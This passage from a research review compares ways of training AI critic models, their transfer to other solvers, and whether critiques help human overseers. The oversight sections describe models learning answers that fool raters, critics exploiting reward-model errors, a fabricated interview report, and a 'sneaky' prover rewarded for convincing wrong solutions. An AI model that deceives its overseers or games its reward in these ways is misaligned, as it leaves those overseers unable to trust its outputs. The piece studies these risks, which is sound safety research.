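But RL4F started from the supervised critic, so it benefited from the human critiques too. The experiment shows that usefulness training can improve on a critic that imitates people, but doesn't show that it can replace the human critiques. RL4F also had more training, and the experiment didn't include a critic trained on human ratings, as CriticGPT was. The critics and GPT-3 are also very weak by 2026 standards.

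### Supervised doesn't mean human

Most later papers include a supervised baseline, but it usually isn't trained on human labels. The supervised critics in Critique-RL, RefCritic and CTRL all learned to imitate critiques written by models, and Yu and colleagues took the preferences for RCO's baseline from a judge model. Xi and colleagues kept only critiques that led to a correct revision, so the data for their supervised baseline was already selected partly for usefulness.

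These baselines imitate critiques written by a model, so a critic trained by reinforcement learning that beats one of them might not beat a critic trained on human critiques. Careful experts might have written much better critiques, or shorter ones that missed more, as CriticGPT's human reviewers did.

Xie and colleagues criticize CriticGPT and Shepherd for relying on human critiques, which limits how far such methods can scale. Yu and colleagues add that the quality of human annotation is uncertain. These are good reasons to look for another training signal, but they don't show that critics trained on one are better.

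### What each signal rewards and misses

The clearest difference is how much human time the training needs. CTRL scored about 1.2 million critiques during training. If a person spent 50 minutes on each, as CriticGPT's reviewers did when writing theirs, that would take a million hours. Rating a critique is faster than writing one, but people still couldn't rate that many. CriticGPT instead trains a reward model on a limited set of human ratings, then uses it to score any number of new critiques. The critic can then learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is the same risk as with a judge model for essays.

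Usefulness rewards and human labels are both noisy. Averaging over several revisions per critique reduces the effect of the solver's luck, and using several raters does the same for individual mistakes. But adding raters won't remove a preference they share, and people may well share a preference for critiques that sound confident and expert. Wang and colleagues include a critique that changes the name of a chemical linked to the smell of older people from nonenal to nonanal. A rater would have to know or look up the chemistry to judge this change, and even then the published studies disagree. A rater in a hurry might reward the critique for its precision. A usefulness reward based on an answer key would penalize a false correction if following it made the solver's answer wrong.

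A usefulness reward can fail to credit a critique that finds a real error, though. In one published example, CriticGPT reviews a function, written by ChatGPT, that should open files only inside the folder `/safedir`. The function checks whether the file's path starts with `/safedir`, but a file in a folder named `/safedir2` also passes that check. CriticGPT correctly points out this security flaw. Suppose the tests use only one file inside the folder and one in an unrelated folder. The function passes these tests before and after the repair, so a usefulness reward gives the critique no more credit than empty praise. A human rater who understands the problem would value the critique highly.

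The critic also learns nothing from being right when the solver would have fixed the error anyway, or when it can't fix the error even after a perfect explanation. Human ratings, by contrast, can reward a correct critique in these cases, but they don't show whether the solver can use it, since an expert may rate a precise critique highly even if it doesn't help a weak solver.

Human ratings and usefulness rewards also treat false alarms differently. In the same review, CriticGPT criticized the function for opening files only for reading and warned of possible vulnerabilities, which is a large overstatement. CriticGPT's raters were told to prefer critiques without such nitpicks. A usefulness reward discourages a false alarm only if the solver acts on it and spoils the answer, so the critic loses no reward for a false complaint that the solver ignores or that accompanies the right diagnosis.

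Human labels are better suited to tasks without tests, where a usefulness reward needs a judge model. But they require suitable examples to label. The bugs planted for CriticGPT were more severe and harder to find than natural ones, and during reinforcement learning the critic became less likely to mention kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Usefulness training avoids this mismatch between planted and natural errors because the critic practices on the solver's mistakes.

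### Combining human critiques with a checkable reward

The two signals miss different things, so it makes sense to combine them. The closest recent example is *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a critic to compare two answers to a request, critique both and choose the better one. However, it combines human critiques with a reward for the critic's choice, not for the usefulness of its critique. The training data has 60,000 pairs labeled with the preferred answer, 12,000 of which also have a human-written critique.

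A larger model first breaks each human critique into key points. A helper model learns from these to write key points for any pair, including the 48,000 without a human critique. The critic gets 0 for choosing the wrong answer, and for choosing the right one it gets

1 + λ × 2m ÷ (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of key points that its critique covers correctly, u the number it omits and e the number it gets wrong. A critique that covers two points, omits one and gets one wrong has 4 ÷ 7, or about 0.57, in place of the fraction. The human critiques thus influence the explanation, while the preference label decides whether the critic earns anything at all.

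The table shows how often the critic chose the right answer, averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitation of the 12,000 human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Reward for the right choice only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Imitating human critiques was the weakest form of training for both models, and it made Qwen slightly worse than no training. The same critiques helped much more when they were used as a source of rewards. Li and colleagues also varied the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000 while keeping all 60,000 preference labels. Results improved as the number rose, so the critiques carry information that the labels don't.

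In another experiment, two frozen models revised answers to math, programming and general requests. The answers improved more with EnGRICH's critiques than with those from the competing methods. This suggests that learning what people notice can make a critic's feedback more useful to a solver, even when usefulness isn't part of the reward. But none of the competing critics was trained on the solver's success, so we can't tell from this experiment whether that signal or human labels would help a solver more.

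### A fair test

No published study appears to compare human labels with a usefulness reward at equal cost. A fair test would train four critics from the same base model, with the same set of attempts and the same supervised stage. One would learn from human ratings through a reward model, one from the solver's success, one from both, and one only from whether its verdicts are correct. The verdict-only critic is necessary because verdicts accounted for most of RefCritic's gain.

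Each critic would get the same budget in dollars. At Shepherd's price, $20,000 buys 2,500 expert critiques. At an assumed $2 an hour, it buys 10,000 hours on a graphics processor, though training the critic on human labels would also take some processor time. Testing several budgets would be more informative than testing one, because a few thousand human labels might produce the better critic at small budgets, while usefulness training might do better once there is enough compute to score many more critiques.

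The result could easily depend on how the critics are compared. Measuring the solver's accuracy would favor the critic trained on that accuracy, and asking the original raters which feedback they prefer would favor the critic trained on their ratings. The comparison would therefore also need measures that no critic was trained on. Experts with a reference solution could count the known faults each critic finds, including those the tests miss, and its false complaints.

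## Does the learned skill carry over to unfamiliar and stronger solvers?

Trained critics often help solvers they have never worked with, but usually less than they help the solver they trained with. On some tests they do worse than untrained critics.

A critic might transfer to another solver of similar strength, to a stronger solver, or to new tasks. Helping a solver of similar strength would show that the critic has learned more than the habits of the solver it was trained with, such as the bugs that solver tends to write or the wording it responds to. Helping a stronger solver would show that a weak model can find faults in work it couldn't have produced itself. Helping on new tasks would show that the critic has learned something about checking work in general.

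### CTRL's critic with GPT-4o

Xie and colleagues (2025) trained CTRL's critic with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as the only solver, then paired the critic with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of problems GPT-4o solved after one and five rounds of critique.

| Critic | CodeContests, 1 round | CodeContests, 5 rounds | LiveCodeBench, 1 round | LiveCodeBench, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.61 | 20.61 | 32.32 | 32.32 |
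| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.24 | 19.52 | 35.36 | 35.54 |
| GPT-4o itself | 20.97 | 20.61 | 34.82 | 35.18 |
| CTRL | 23.03 | 25.45 | 33.39 | 34.11 |

On CodeContests, GPT-4o was much stronger than Qwen2.5-Coder, which solved only 7.88% of the problems unaided. The benchmark therefore tested whether a weaker critic could help a stronger solver. CTRL raised GPT-4o's score by 2.4 points in one round and 4.8 in five.

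CTRL's critiques worked about as well for GPT-4o as for Qwen2.5-Coder, but the one-round gain was smaller than the 3.9 points CTRL had added for Qwen2.5-Coder because GPT-4o had more correct programs to break. GPT-4o repaired 6.3% of its wrong programs and broke 12.4% of its correct ones, compared with 5.1% and 10.8% for Qwen2.5-Coder.

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o started less than two points ahead of Qwen2.5-Coder, so the two solvers were about equally strong. GPT-4o did worse with CTRL than with the same critic before training, while Qwen2.5-Coder did better, so some of what the critic learned may have suited only Qwen2.5-Coder. GPT-4o's drop is small, though, because the percentages imply about 560 attempts, and two points is only about 11 of them.

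On MBPP+, the set of basic programming problems, CTRL barely changed GPT-4o's score, while the other two critics lowered it slightly. Xie and colleagues conclude that CTRL generalizes well to other solvers, but their evidence comes mostly from CodeContests.

### Reasoning models and larger models

In 2025, Xi and colleagues tried Critique-RL's 7-billion-parameter critic with two other solvers, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. The test problems came from MATH-500, which resembles the critic's training problems, and TheoremQA, which was new to the critic and asks university-level questions in fields such as mathematics, physics and finance.

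| Critic | R1-Distill, MATH-500 | R1-Distill, TheoremQA | 72B, MATH-500 | 72B, TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.60% | 21.63% | 79.14% | 21.38% |
| Supervised only | 85.60% | 29.75% | 79.20% | 21.63% |
| CTRL's method | 85.80% | 29.00% | 79.40% | 21.50% |
| Critique-RL | 86.60% | 30.38% | 80.34% | 23.50% |

R1-Distill gained 8.75 points on TheoremQA, but the supervised critic had already produced 8.13 of those points, even though only 24.38% of its verdicts were right. R1-Distill answered 21.63% of the questions correctly, so a critic that approved every answer would have been right 21.63% of the time. The supervised critic apparently approved nearly everything, so R1-Distill probably benefited more from a second attempt than from the advice. Many of its first answers may have been unfinished or in the wrong format.

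The gains with the 72-billion-parameter solver are smaller but more convincing. Critique-RL added 1.2 points on MATH-500 and 2.1 on TheoremQA, while the other critics added almost nothing, so a second attempt alone wasn't enough to produce those gains.

Tang and colleagues report that RefCritic also helped larger models, but by filtering votes rather than through revision. A solver answered each AIME25 problem many times, a 14-billion-parameter RefCritic discarded the answers it judged wrong, and the most common remaining answer was taken as the final answer. With 32 answers per problem, this raised the accuracy of QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, by 1.5 points over an unfiltered vote, which is less than half a problem on the 30-problem test. The gain was 1.1 points over a vote in which QwQ filtered its own answers.

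Because the solvers never read the critiques, this result shows that the critic's verdicts transferred but not whether its advice would. Some of the solvers may also have been larger than the critic without being stronger. This RefCritic started from a reasoning model, while Qwen2.5-72B doesn't write out long reasoning, so the critic was probably better at competition mathematics.

### CADDIE with three unfamiliar agents

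In a broader 2026 test, Polezhaev and colleagues trained CADDIE's critics with a Qwen3-4B agent, then used them with three other agents on the same MuSiQue questions. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, is the closest in strength to the original agent. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Agent | Supplied passages: no critic | Untrained Qwen3-4B | CADDIE | Wikipedia: no critic | Untrained Qwen3-4B | CADDIE |
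|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 21.6 | 23.3 | 46.9 | 10.4 | 16.1 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4 | 34.8 | 41.6 | 19.9 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6 | 45.3 | 55.9 | 26.7 | 23.7 | 27.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 51.0 | 20.1 | 19.8 | 26.3 |

With supplied passages, CADDIE added 9.31 to 13.19 points for the unfamiliar agents, roughly half or less of the 25 points it added for its own agent. With Wikipedia searches, it added 0.81 to 6.19 points, and both Qwen agents' gains were well within the margin of error.

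The 4-billion-parameter critic helped Kimi K3, a far larger model. But Kimi K3 did worse alone than Qwen3.8-27B, which suggests that something other than research ability was holding it back. Each run had to fit within 8,192 tokens, and an answer counted only if it matched a reference apart from capitals, punctuation and articles. The critic had trained under these rules, so it may have helped Kimi K3 meet them.

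Transfer also seems to depend on when the critic gives feedback during training. Polezhaev and colleagues trained another version only at points where the Qwen3-4B agent asked for help. It did about as well as their main version with that agent, but transferred less consistently to other agents and tasks. They suggest that different agents ask for help in different situations, so this critic was trained on too narrow a range of them. Their main method gives the critic more variety by interrupting the agent at random steps.

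### Does it help to match the critic to the solver?

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* directly tests matching critics to solvers on writing tasks. Three critics started as the same Qwen3-8B model and trained with the TAISCORE reward, each with a different solver. Revisions based on their critiques were then used to train one target solver, also Qwen3-8B. The scores are that solver's WritingBench results after training, answering without a critic.

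| Critic trained with | WritingBench | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (the target) | 75.96 | +3.63 |
| No solver (untrained gpt-oss-120b) | 75.41 | +3.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.08 | +2.75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.62 | +2.29 |
| No critic (starting solver) | 72.33 | – |

The critics that had trained with smaller solvers produced 63% and 76% of the matched critic's gain. This probably overstates how much of their skill transferred, because second attempts and the selection of preferred revisions would have produced some gain with any critic. The trained 8-billion-parameter critics beat the untrained 120-billion-parameter one only when paired with the solver they had trained with. A user who has a large general model but no time to train a critic for a particular solver may do better with the large model.

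Kim and colleagues also compared untrained critics of different sizes. For each of five solvers, they replaced an 8-billion-parameter critic with one of 32 or 70 billion parameters from the same family. A judge model rated the larger critic's advice higher in every case, by 0.10 to 0.33 on a ten-point scale. But on average the solvers followed that advice slightly less closely, and the gains from revision were only 0.02 to 0.15 larger.

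They consider these extra gains small. On the 100-point scale used in the matching test, however, the gains average 0.9 points, about the same as the difference between the matched critic and the one trained with Qwen3-4B. It seems inconsistent to dismiss one gain and emphasize the other, even though one test scores immediate revisions and the other scores a solver after training.

Changing the solver made a larger difference. When a larger model revised the same draft using the same critique, it followed the advice more closely and improved the draft by 0.31 to 0.56 points more. But a larger model may improve a smaller one's draft without any advice, and Kim and colleagues didn't test that.

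Before training CTRL, Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming with critics that could see test results. On average across critics of three sizes, a 32-billion-parameter solver solved 27% more problems after critiques, while a 7-billion-parameter solver solved 7% fewer. They conclude that critics weaker than their solver usually do harm, but their figures don't clearly support this, because a 14-billion-parameter critic helped the 32-billion-parameter solver solve 30% more. Before averaging, the percentages are all multiples of a ninth, a tenth or an eleventh, so each probably reflects a change of five problems at most.

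### Why some solvers gain more than others

How well a critic transfers depends partly on whether the new solver can use feedback. Cupiał and colleagues measured this in 2026 by pairing thirteen models as solvers with the same thirteen as teachers, which gave 169 pairs for each of the four tasks. They then calculated how much of the variation in gains they could predict from knowing only the solver or only the teacher.

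The solver's identity explained 77.1% to 96.5% of the variation in how much a pair improved, depending on the task, and the teacher's identity explained 1.3% to 12.4%. Knowing the solver is therefore far more useful for predicting a pair's improvement than knowing the teacher.

These percentages depend partly on which models were tested. The models varied widely in size, and the teacher's share would probably be larger with a narrower range of solvers. The gains also include any improvement a solver would have made by trying again without the teacher's feedback. For a given solver, the choice of teacher could still matter a lot.

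A solver's strength also doesn't reliably predict how much it will gain from feedback. GPT-OSS-120B did better than Gemma4-31B on the first attempt in three of the four tasks, but Gemma4-31B usually gained much more from feedback and finished ahead. So a critic may seem to transfer badly to a stronger solver because the solver is bad at using feedback.

Better solvers weren't always better teachers. Cupiał and colleagues compared pairs of teachers helping the same solver. In 29% to 41% of these comparisons, the teacher that solved fewer problems on its own first attempt produced the better results. If solving and teaching were unrelated, that figure would be about 50%, so solving ability does help, but not reliably. These teachers were ordinary models following a prompt, and training might make the choice of critic matter more.

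### Using a weak model's best critiques

If a weaker solver can be a useful teacher, one option is to collect its critiques and keep the ones that work. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, use this idea to train a stronger model. The weak critic's weights don't change. In each round:

1. The strong model answers a question several times, and the weak model critiques each answer.
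2. The strong model revises each answer using its critique.
3. A filter keeps the critique only if the revision is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful.
4. A frozen copy of the strong model reads each remaining critique and works out how probable each next word of the original answer should be. The strong model then trains to give similar probabilities without seeing the critique.

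The aim is for the strong model to behave as if it had received the advice, without needing the critic. Jin and colleagues report that the strong model improved over successive rounds. The correctness check alone doesn't prove that a critique helped, because a critique also passes when the first answer was right and the revision stayed right. In those cases, the relevance check has to exclude empty praise.

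They first tested a weaker model's critiques on a stronger model, without training either. On 60 AIME problems, Qwen3-1.7B scored 40.0% alone, but its critiques raised Qwen3-8B from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two more problems. They also paired Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, with Phi-4, which has 14 billion. The next table shows how often at least one of Phi-4's 16 final answers was right on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on IFEval, which tests instruction following. In the last two rows, all 16 revisions used the same critique, taken from one of the 16 answers.

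| Feedback to Phi-4 | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None, 16 fresh answers | 83.84% | 77.82% |
| A critique of each answer | 90.40% | 90.76% |
| One critique, chosen at random | 87.37% | 88.54% |
| One critique that had spoiled a right answer, if there was one | 83.33% | 87.99% |

On IFEval, about 10 of the 13 points gained remained even with the harmful critiques. Most of the benefit seems to come from rereading the instructions and the answer, although Jin and colleagues didn't test revision without a critique. On GPQA Diamond, the harmful critiques removed the entire gain, so the critique's content matters much more there. Some of that drop may also occur because revisions based on the same critique resemble each other, which lowers the chance that at least one of the 16 is right.

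In the first two rows, the revised answers also use more compute, because Phi-4 writes each one twice. Comparing eight revised answers with 16 fresh ones is fairer. The revised answers still score higher on IFEval (88.1% to 77.8%) and GPQA Diamond (86.4% to 83.8%), but they score lower in the AIME test with the Qwen models (85.0% to 86.7%).

### New kinds of task

Critics transfer best to tasks that resemble their training. With its own 7-billion-parameter solver, Critique-RL raised accuracy from 80.3% to 89.7% on SVAMP. SVAMP is a set of short arithmetic problems much like those in GSM8K, which was in the critic's training data. On TheoremQA, Critique-RL raised accuracy only from 19.4% to 21.4%, and the supervised critic reached 20.5%.

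Tang and colleagues trained RefCritic only on mathematics, then tested it on programming and science questions. With Qwen2.5-14B as the solver, LiveCodeBench accuracy rose from 18.9% to 22.9%, but the untrained critic also raised it, to 20.9%. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 19.5% to 20.0%, or about one question. The reasoning version gained 3.1 points in programming and 0.6 in science. It helped more when used to filter votes on the science questions, raising accuracy from 61.6% to 65.1%.

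CTRL's ability to judge answers also carried over to some extent. In the JudgeBench test, its critic had to choose the better of two GPT-4o answers on subjects that included general knowledge and mathematics as well as programming. It chose correctly 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

CADDIE ran the hardest transfer test, because it changed the tools and the goal as well as the subject. Polezhaev and colleagues trained its critics on MuSiQue, either with supplied passages or with Wikipedia, then used them on DeepDive, which requires web research, and on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The success rates below are in percent, with the original agent first and a new one second.

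| Critic | DeepDive | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 / 48.8 | 44.7 / 50.3 | 31.3 / 74.4 |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 28.9 / 46.1 | 42.5 / 53.8 | 31.9 / 74.4 |
| CADDIE, trained on supplied passages | 29.1 / 44.5 | 45.0 / 59.1 | 37.5 / 75.6 |
| CADDIE, trained on Wikipedia | 34.4 / 49.8 | 48.8 / 58.1 | 36.9 / 78.1 |

The new agent was Qwen3.8-27B. Eleven of the twelve results were higher with a trained critic than with no critic. The exception was the new agent on DeepDive, which lost more than four points with the critic trained on supplied passages. Perhaps that critic had learned to give feedback as if the answer were somewhere in a small collection.

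The tests used only 64 DeepDive tasks, 40 shop tasks and 20 airline tasks. Each agent attempted every task eight times, but repeating the same 20 airline tasks doesn't show how the critic would do on others. The consistent direction of the results is more persuasive than any single gain.

The critic also changed its advice to suit the task. On DeepDive, it mostly recommended either searching again or giving an answer. In customer service, it more often recommended checking a record, asking the customer or taking an action. On DeepDive, the smaller agent benefited most from advice about what to search for, and the larger one from being told to answer with the evidence it already had. This suggests the critic wasn't just repeating one instruction. However, the agents chose when to ask for advice, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each kind.

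### What is the critic passing on?

A critic may help a new solver because it is good at diagnosing errors in general, but also because it gives better verdicts, leaks answers or prompts another attempt. CTRL's results with GPT-4o on CodeContests offer the best evidence for diagnosis. GPT-4o made no real progress over five rounds of its own critiques, so the 4.8 points it gained over five rounds with CTRL can't come from extra attempts alone. About 4.5 of those points came from repairing more wrong programs and only 0.4 from breaking fewer right ones. Better verdicts could still have contributed, because the loop ends when the critic approves a program, even a wrong one.

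Leaked answers probably don't explain much of the gain either. To leak a solution, CTRL would have to solve a problem that GPT-4o had failed. Its base model solved only 7.9% of all the problems, and most of those were presumably easy enough for GPT-4o too. Yet GPT-4o repaired 9.9% of its wrong programs over the five rounds. CTRL may often have suggested an algorithm that GPT-4o could program correctly, even though CTRL couldn't have done so itself.

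CADDIE's critics could more easily have revealed the answer. In one shop example, a customer asked for two exchanges, then withdrew them and asked only to return an item. The critic told the agent which function to call and gave the item's number. Almost any agent could follow that advice, which helps explain why it transfers. But the critic still had to notice that the customer had changed plans, and a competing critic in the same situation was still reviewing the old request.

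Another comparison suggests that CADDIE's critic had mainly learned how to do its training task well. With supplied passages, the original critic added only 2 points for its partner, the Qwen3-4B agent, once that agent had itself trained on MuSiQue. The same critic added 9.3 points for Qwen3.8-27B, an unfamiliar model that started at almost the same level (46.6%, against 49.7% for the trained agent). The trained agent had probably already learned much of what the critic's feedback offered, such as when to keep searching and when to answer, while Qwen3.8-27B hadn't.

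## Does feedback that helps a model also inform a human overseer?

The transfer tests tried critics only on other models, but some of the interest in critics comes from the hope that they will help people. As models take on harder work, their supervisors find it harder to tell good answers from bad ones. AI safety researchers call the problem of supervising such work "scalable oversight". This difficulty also affects training, because many models learn from human ratings. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, warn that if raters don't check carefully, a model may learn to write answers that look good to them but have systematic flaws.

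Several papers on usefulness training present their critics as a step towards scalable oversight. Xi and colleagues consider Critique-RL promising for this because its critic also helped on unfamiliar tasks. Yu and colleagues make a similar point about RCO, whose small critics improved the answers of a 70-billion-parameter solver. Jin and colleagues include "scalable oversight" in their paper's title.

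All three measure whether a solver's answers improve. McAleese and colleagues use the term "scalable oversight" more narrowly, to mean making a human judge better at assessing answers, and they treat making the model more capable as a separate goal. A solver could improve a great deal without its human overseer understanding its work any better.

### From a correct revision to an informed person

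Getting from the first goal to the second takes an argument along these lines:

1. The solver read the critique and then wrote a correct revision.
2. So the critique identified the error in the first attempt.
3. So a person who reads the critique will see the error.

Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1, because the solver may have succeeded for another reason, such as finding the error itself on a second look or copying a leaked solution. The advice may also work without describing the error. "Rewrite this as a loop that keeps the two largest distinct values" would probably repair the second-largest function, but it doesn't explain what was wrong with the original.

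Jin and colleagues consider it an advantage that their weak critic can help without finding every error, for example by suggesting that the solver check a boundary case. In one test, they took a single critique that had led to a correct revision of one wrong answer and gave it to Phi-4 with each of its 16 answers to the same question. On GPQA Diamond, at least one of the 16 revisions was right 92.4% of the time, compared with 90.4% when each answer had its own critique. The shared critique clearly didn't need to describe the particular answer it accompanied, but they had used the answer key to choose it, and it may have contained the solution.

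Step 3 can fail even if the critique identifies the error. "Ties break the −2 rank" correctly diagnoses the bug in the second-largest function, and a good solver could act on it. Someone who doesn't know that −2 means the second item from the end in Python would learn little from it. If the critic and solver had trained together, the wording could in principle be a convention that only they understand. A correct diagnosis may also come with four false complaints, which a solver can easily ignore but a person has to check one by one.

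An overseer also needs to hear about flaws that no revision can fix. Suppose a model writes a report on interviews that never took place. The overseer should reject the report, because rewriting it can't supply the interviews. A reward based on whether feedback improves the revision gives the critic no credit for reporting the fabrication.

### What model critiques did for people in 2022

Saunders and colleagues tested directly whether a model's critiques help people find flaws. They trained the critic to imitate human critiques and did not reward it for usefulness. Paid labelers read summaries that answered a question about a long passage, and listed as many flaws as they could. Half worked alone, and the other half also saw eight of the model's critiques, which they could accept, edit or ignore. Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading. The people who wrote those summaries knew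 what flaw they had planted, and they judged which of the labelers' critiques were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Labelers alone | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The share of valid critiques hardly changed, so the labelers weren't just accepting whatever the model offered. But the number of invalid critiques rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary by these figures, and more than half of the labelers still missed the planted flaw. With help, labelers found something to criticize in 78% of the summaries written by the model, up from 54% without it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

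This is good evidence that critiques can inform people, at least on an easy task. Labelers needed up to about ten minutes per summary and were told to read only as much of the passage as necessary. A critic may be more valuable on tasks people can't do alone, but its mistakes are also harder for them to reject on those tasks.

The same study had the model revise its own summaries. Its ordinary critiques brought no clear improvement over revising without a critique. Revisions did improve when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it predicted people would find most helpful, although sampling several revisions without any critique and choosing the best may have worked better. The critiques clearly helped people but did rather little for the model's revisions, so their usefulness to people was a poor guide to their usefulness to the model, though the two tests used different measures.

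### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't describe

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model detects flaws with how well it explains them. The model writes two answers to the same question, and there are two ways to choose between them. The first uses the model's own estimate of the probability that each answer has a flaw. In the second, the model critiques each answer, and a person judges how valid and serious the critiques are. If the first method chooses better answers, the model must be detecting something that its critiques don't convey.

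On summaries, the first method did better than critiques, and the gap didn't shrink in larger models. The first method also did better on a logic task, but critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. Part of the gap on summaries may arise because the model recognizes the style of a labeler who tends to write flawed summaries, in which case it has no specific flaw to describe.

Rewarding a critic for correct verdicts trains it to detect errors but puts no direct pressure on its explanations. Rewarding it for feedback that helps a solver also encourages it to put what it detects into words, but only the solver has to be able to use those words.

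### People working with CriticGPT

CriticGPT learned from human ratings, so its results also don't test critics trained to help another model improve, but they do show how people use a critic's output. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a review form with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. The contractors often deleted comments but rarely added their own.

On bugs that ChatGPT had made naturally, contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's, so they contributed mainly by removing some of its mistakes. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a second trainer preferred the joint reviews to an unassisted person's more than 60% of the time.

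McAleese and colleagues then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

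The comparison is striking but not quite fair, because the 24% comes only from answers that the critic had flagged, which were probably worse than average. Some of the difference may therefore come from choosing the right answers to recheck, which is useful but isn't the same as explaining a flaw. A persuasive false critique could also lower a rating, and OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labeling mistakes after seeing invented bugs.

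The best test would be to train one model on ratings from assisted people and another on ratings from unassisted people, then see which behaves better. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to better models, but noted that critics might introduce consistent new biases into the ratings.

### Newer studies of people reading AI evaluations

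In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested 32 participants with bachelor's degrees on questions from Chinese exams in mathematics and English. They chose questions on which models outperformed the participants. Participants answered without help, after reading two answers by a Qwen2.5 model, or after reading two answers and two critiques of those answers by the same model. None of the models had been trained as a critic.

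| Exam and model | People alone | With two answers | With answers and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

Wen and colleagues conclude that critiques, and critiques of critiques, allow effective human oversight. But most of the improvement in accuracy came from reading the model's answers. Adding critiques changed accuracy by +3, +2, +8 and −3 points. The percentages imply 64 judgments per cell, so these are changes of two, one, five and two judgments, which could easily be due to chance.

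With the smaller model's critiques, participants' confidence in mathematics rose from 2.6 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, and they answered two more questions correctly. If that pattern holds, critiques could make overseers more confident without making them much more accurate. Critiques written by people did somewhat better in a separate experiment on easier exams, raising readers' accuracy on all five tasks by 1.6 to 8.1 points.

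Two small studies from 2026 suggest how an AI evaluation can mislead its reader. In *EduPanel*, education experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They changed their own ratings almost as often after reading a correct assessment (17%) as after reading a wrong one (21%), so noticing an error often had no effect on their rating.

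In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper using the same AI critique. They gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement might mean that the critique informed everyone equally well, or that it anchored them all to one opinion. Four ratings are too few to tell which, but anchoring is a danger because a supervisor might take such agreement as a sign of reliability.

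### Human raters and a usefulness-trained critic

RCO's human evaluation addresses the question more directly because it tests a critic trained on the solver's revisions. Yu and colleagues had three doctoral students compare critiques of 200 answers, which were not limited to mathematics or code. The students also compared the revisions that LLaMA-2-7B wrote after each critique. The table gives RCO's lead, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

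| RCO's critic compared with | Lead on critiques | Lead on revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Same 8B model, untrained | +31.0 | +22.5 |
| Same 8B model, trained on ranked critiques | +8.5 | +20.5 |
| Untrained 70B model | +50.5 | +19.5 |

The students preferred RCO's critiques in every comparison, so training the critic to help a solver didn't make its critiques worse for human readers overall. But the strength of the students' preference poorly predicted how much the critiques helped the solver. RCO's lead on critiques varied from 8.5 to 50.5 points, while its lead on revisions stayed at about 20.

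On question answering, the critic whose critiques were preferred even had the less preferred revisions. The students preferred RCO's critiques to the untrained model's by 20 points, but preferred the untrained model's revisions by 5. Compared with the critic trained on rankings, RCO lost by 7.5 points on critiques and won by 10 on revisions. With 40 answers per task, a 5-point lead is only two answers. The raters also agreed with each other less often about critiques (59% to 63% of the time) than about revisions (74% to 80%), so some of the mismatch is probably noise.

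Yu and colleagues asked the students to choose their main reason for each preference from four options: accuracy, thorough analysis of errors, clarity, and constructive suggestions. RCO's critiques stood out for their accuracy, clarity, and steps that a solver could follow. The critic trained on rankings tended to write fuller analyses with vaguer suggestions, and it was sometimes wrong. In one case it criticized the article instead of the summary.

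A short list of correct steps is ideal for a solver, but an overseer deciding whether to trust an answer may get more from a full, accurate account of its errors. The students only stated their preferences, so the evaluation doesn't show whether either critic helped them notice an error.

### Does writing for a model checker help human checkers?

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bears on the same issue, though it studied solutions to math problems instead of critiques. The researchers first trained a GPT-4-family model on grade-school math with a reward only for correct answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately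 than the original model's.

The researchers then trained the model in a game with a much smaller verifier. Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier trains on right and wrong solutions from earlier rounds, and learns to score the right ones higher.
2. The larger model, the prover, trains in two roles. As the "helpful" prover, it earns the most for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As the "sneaky" prover, it earns the most for wrong solutions that convince it.

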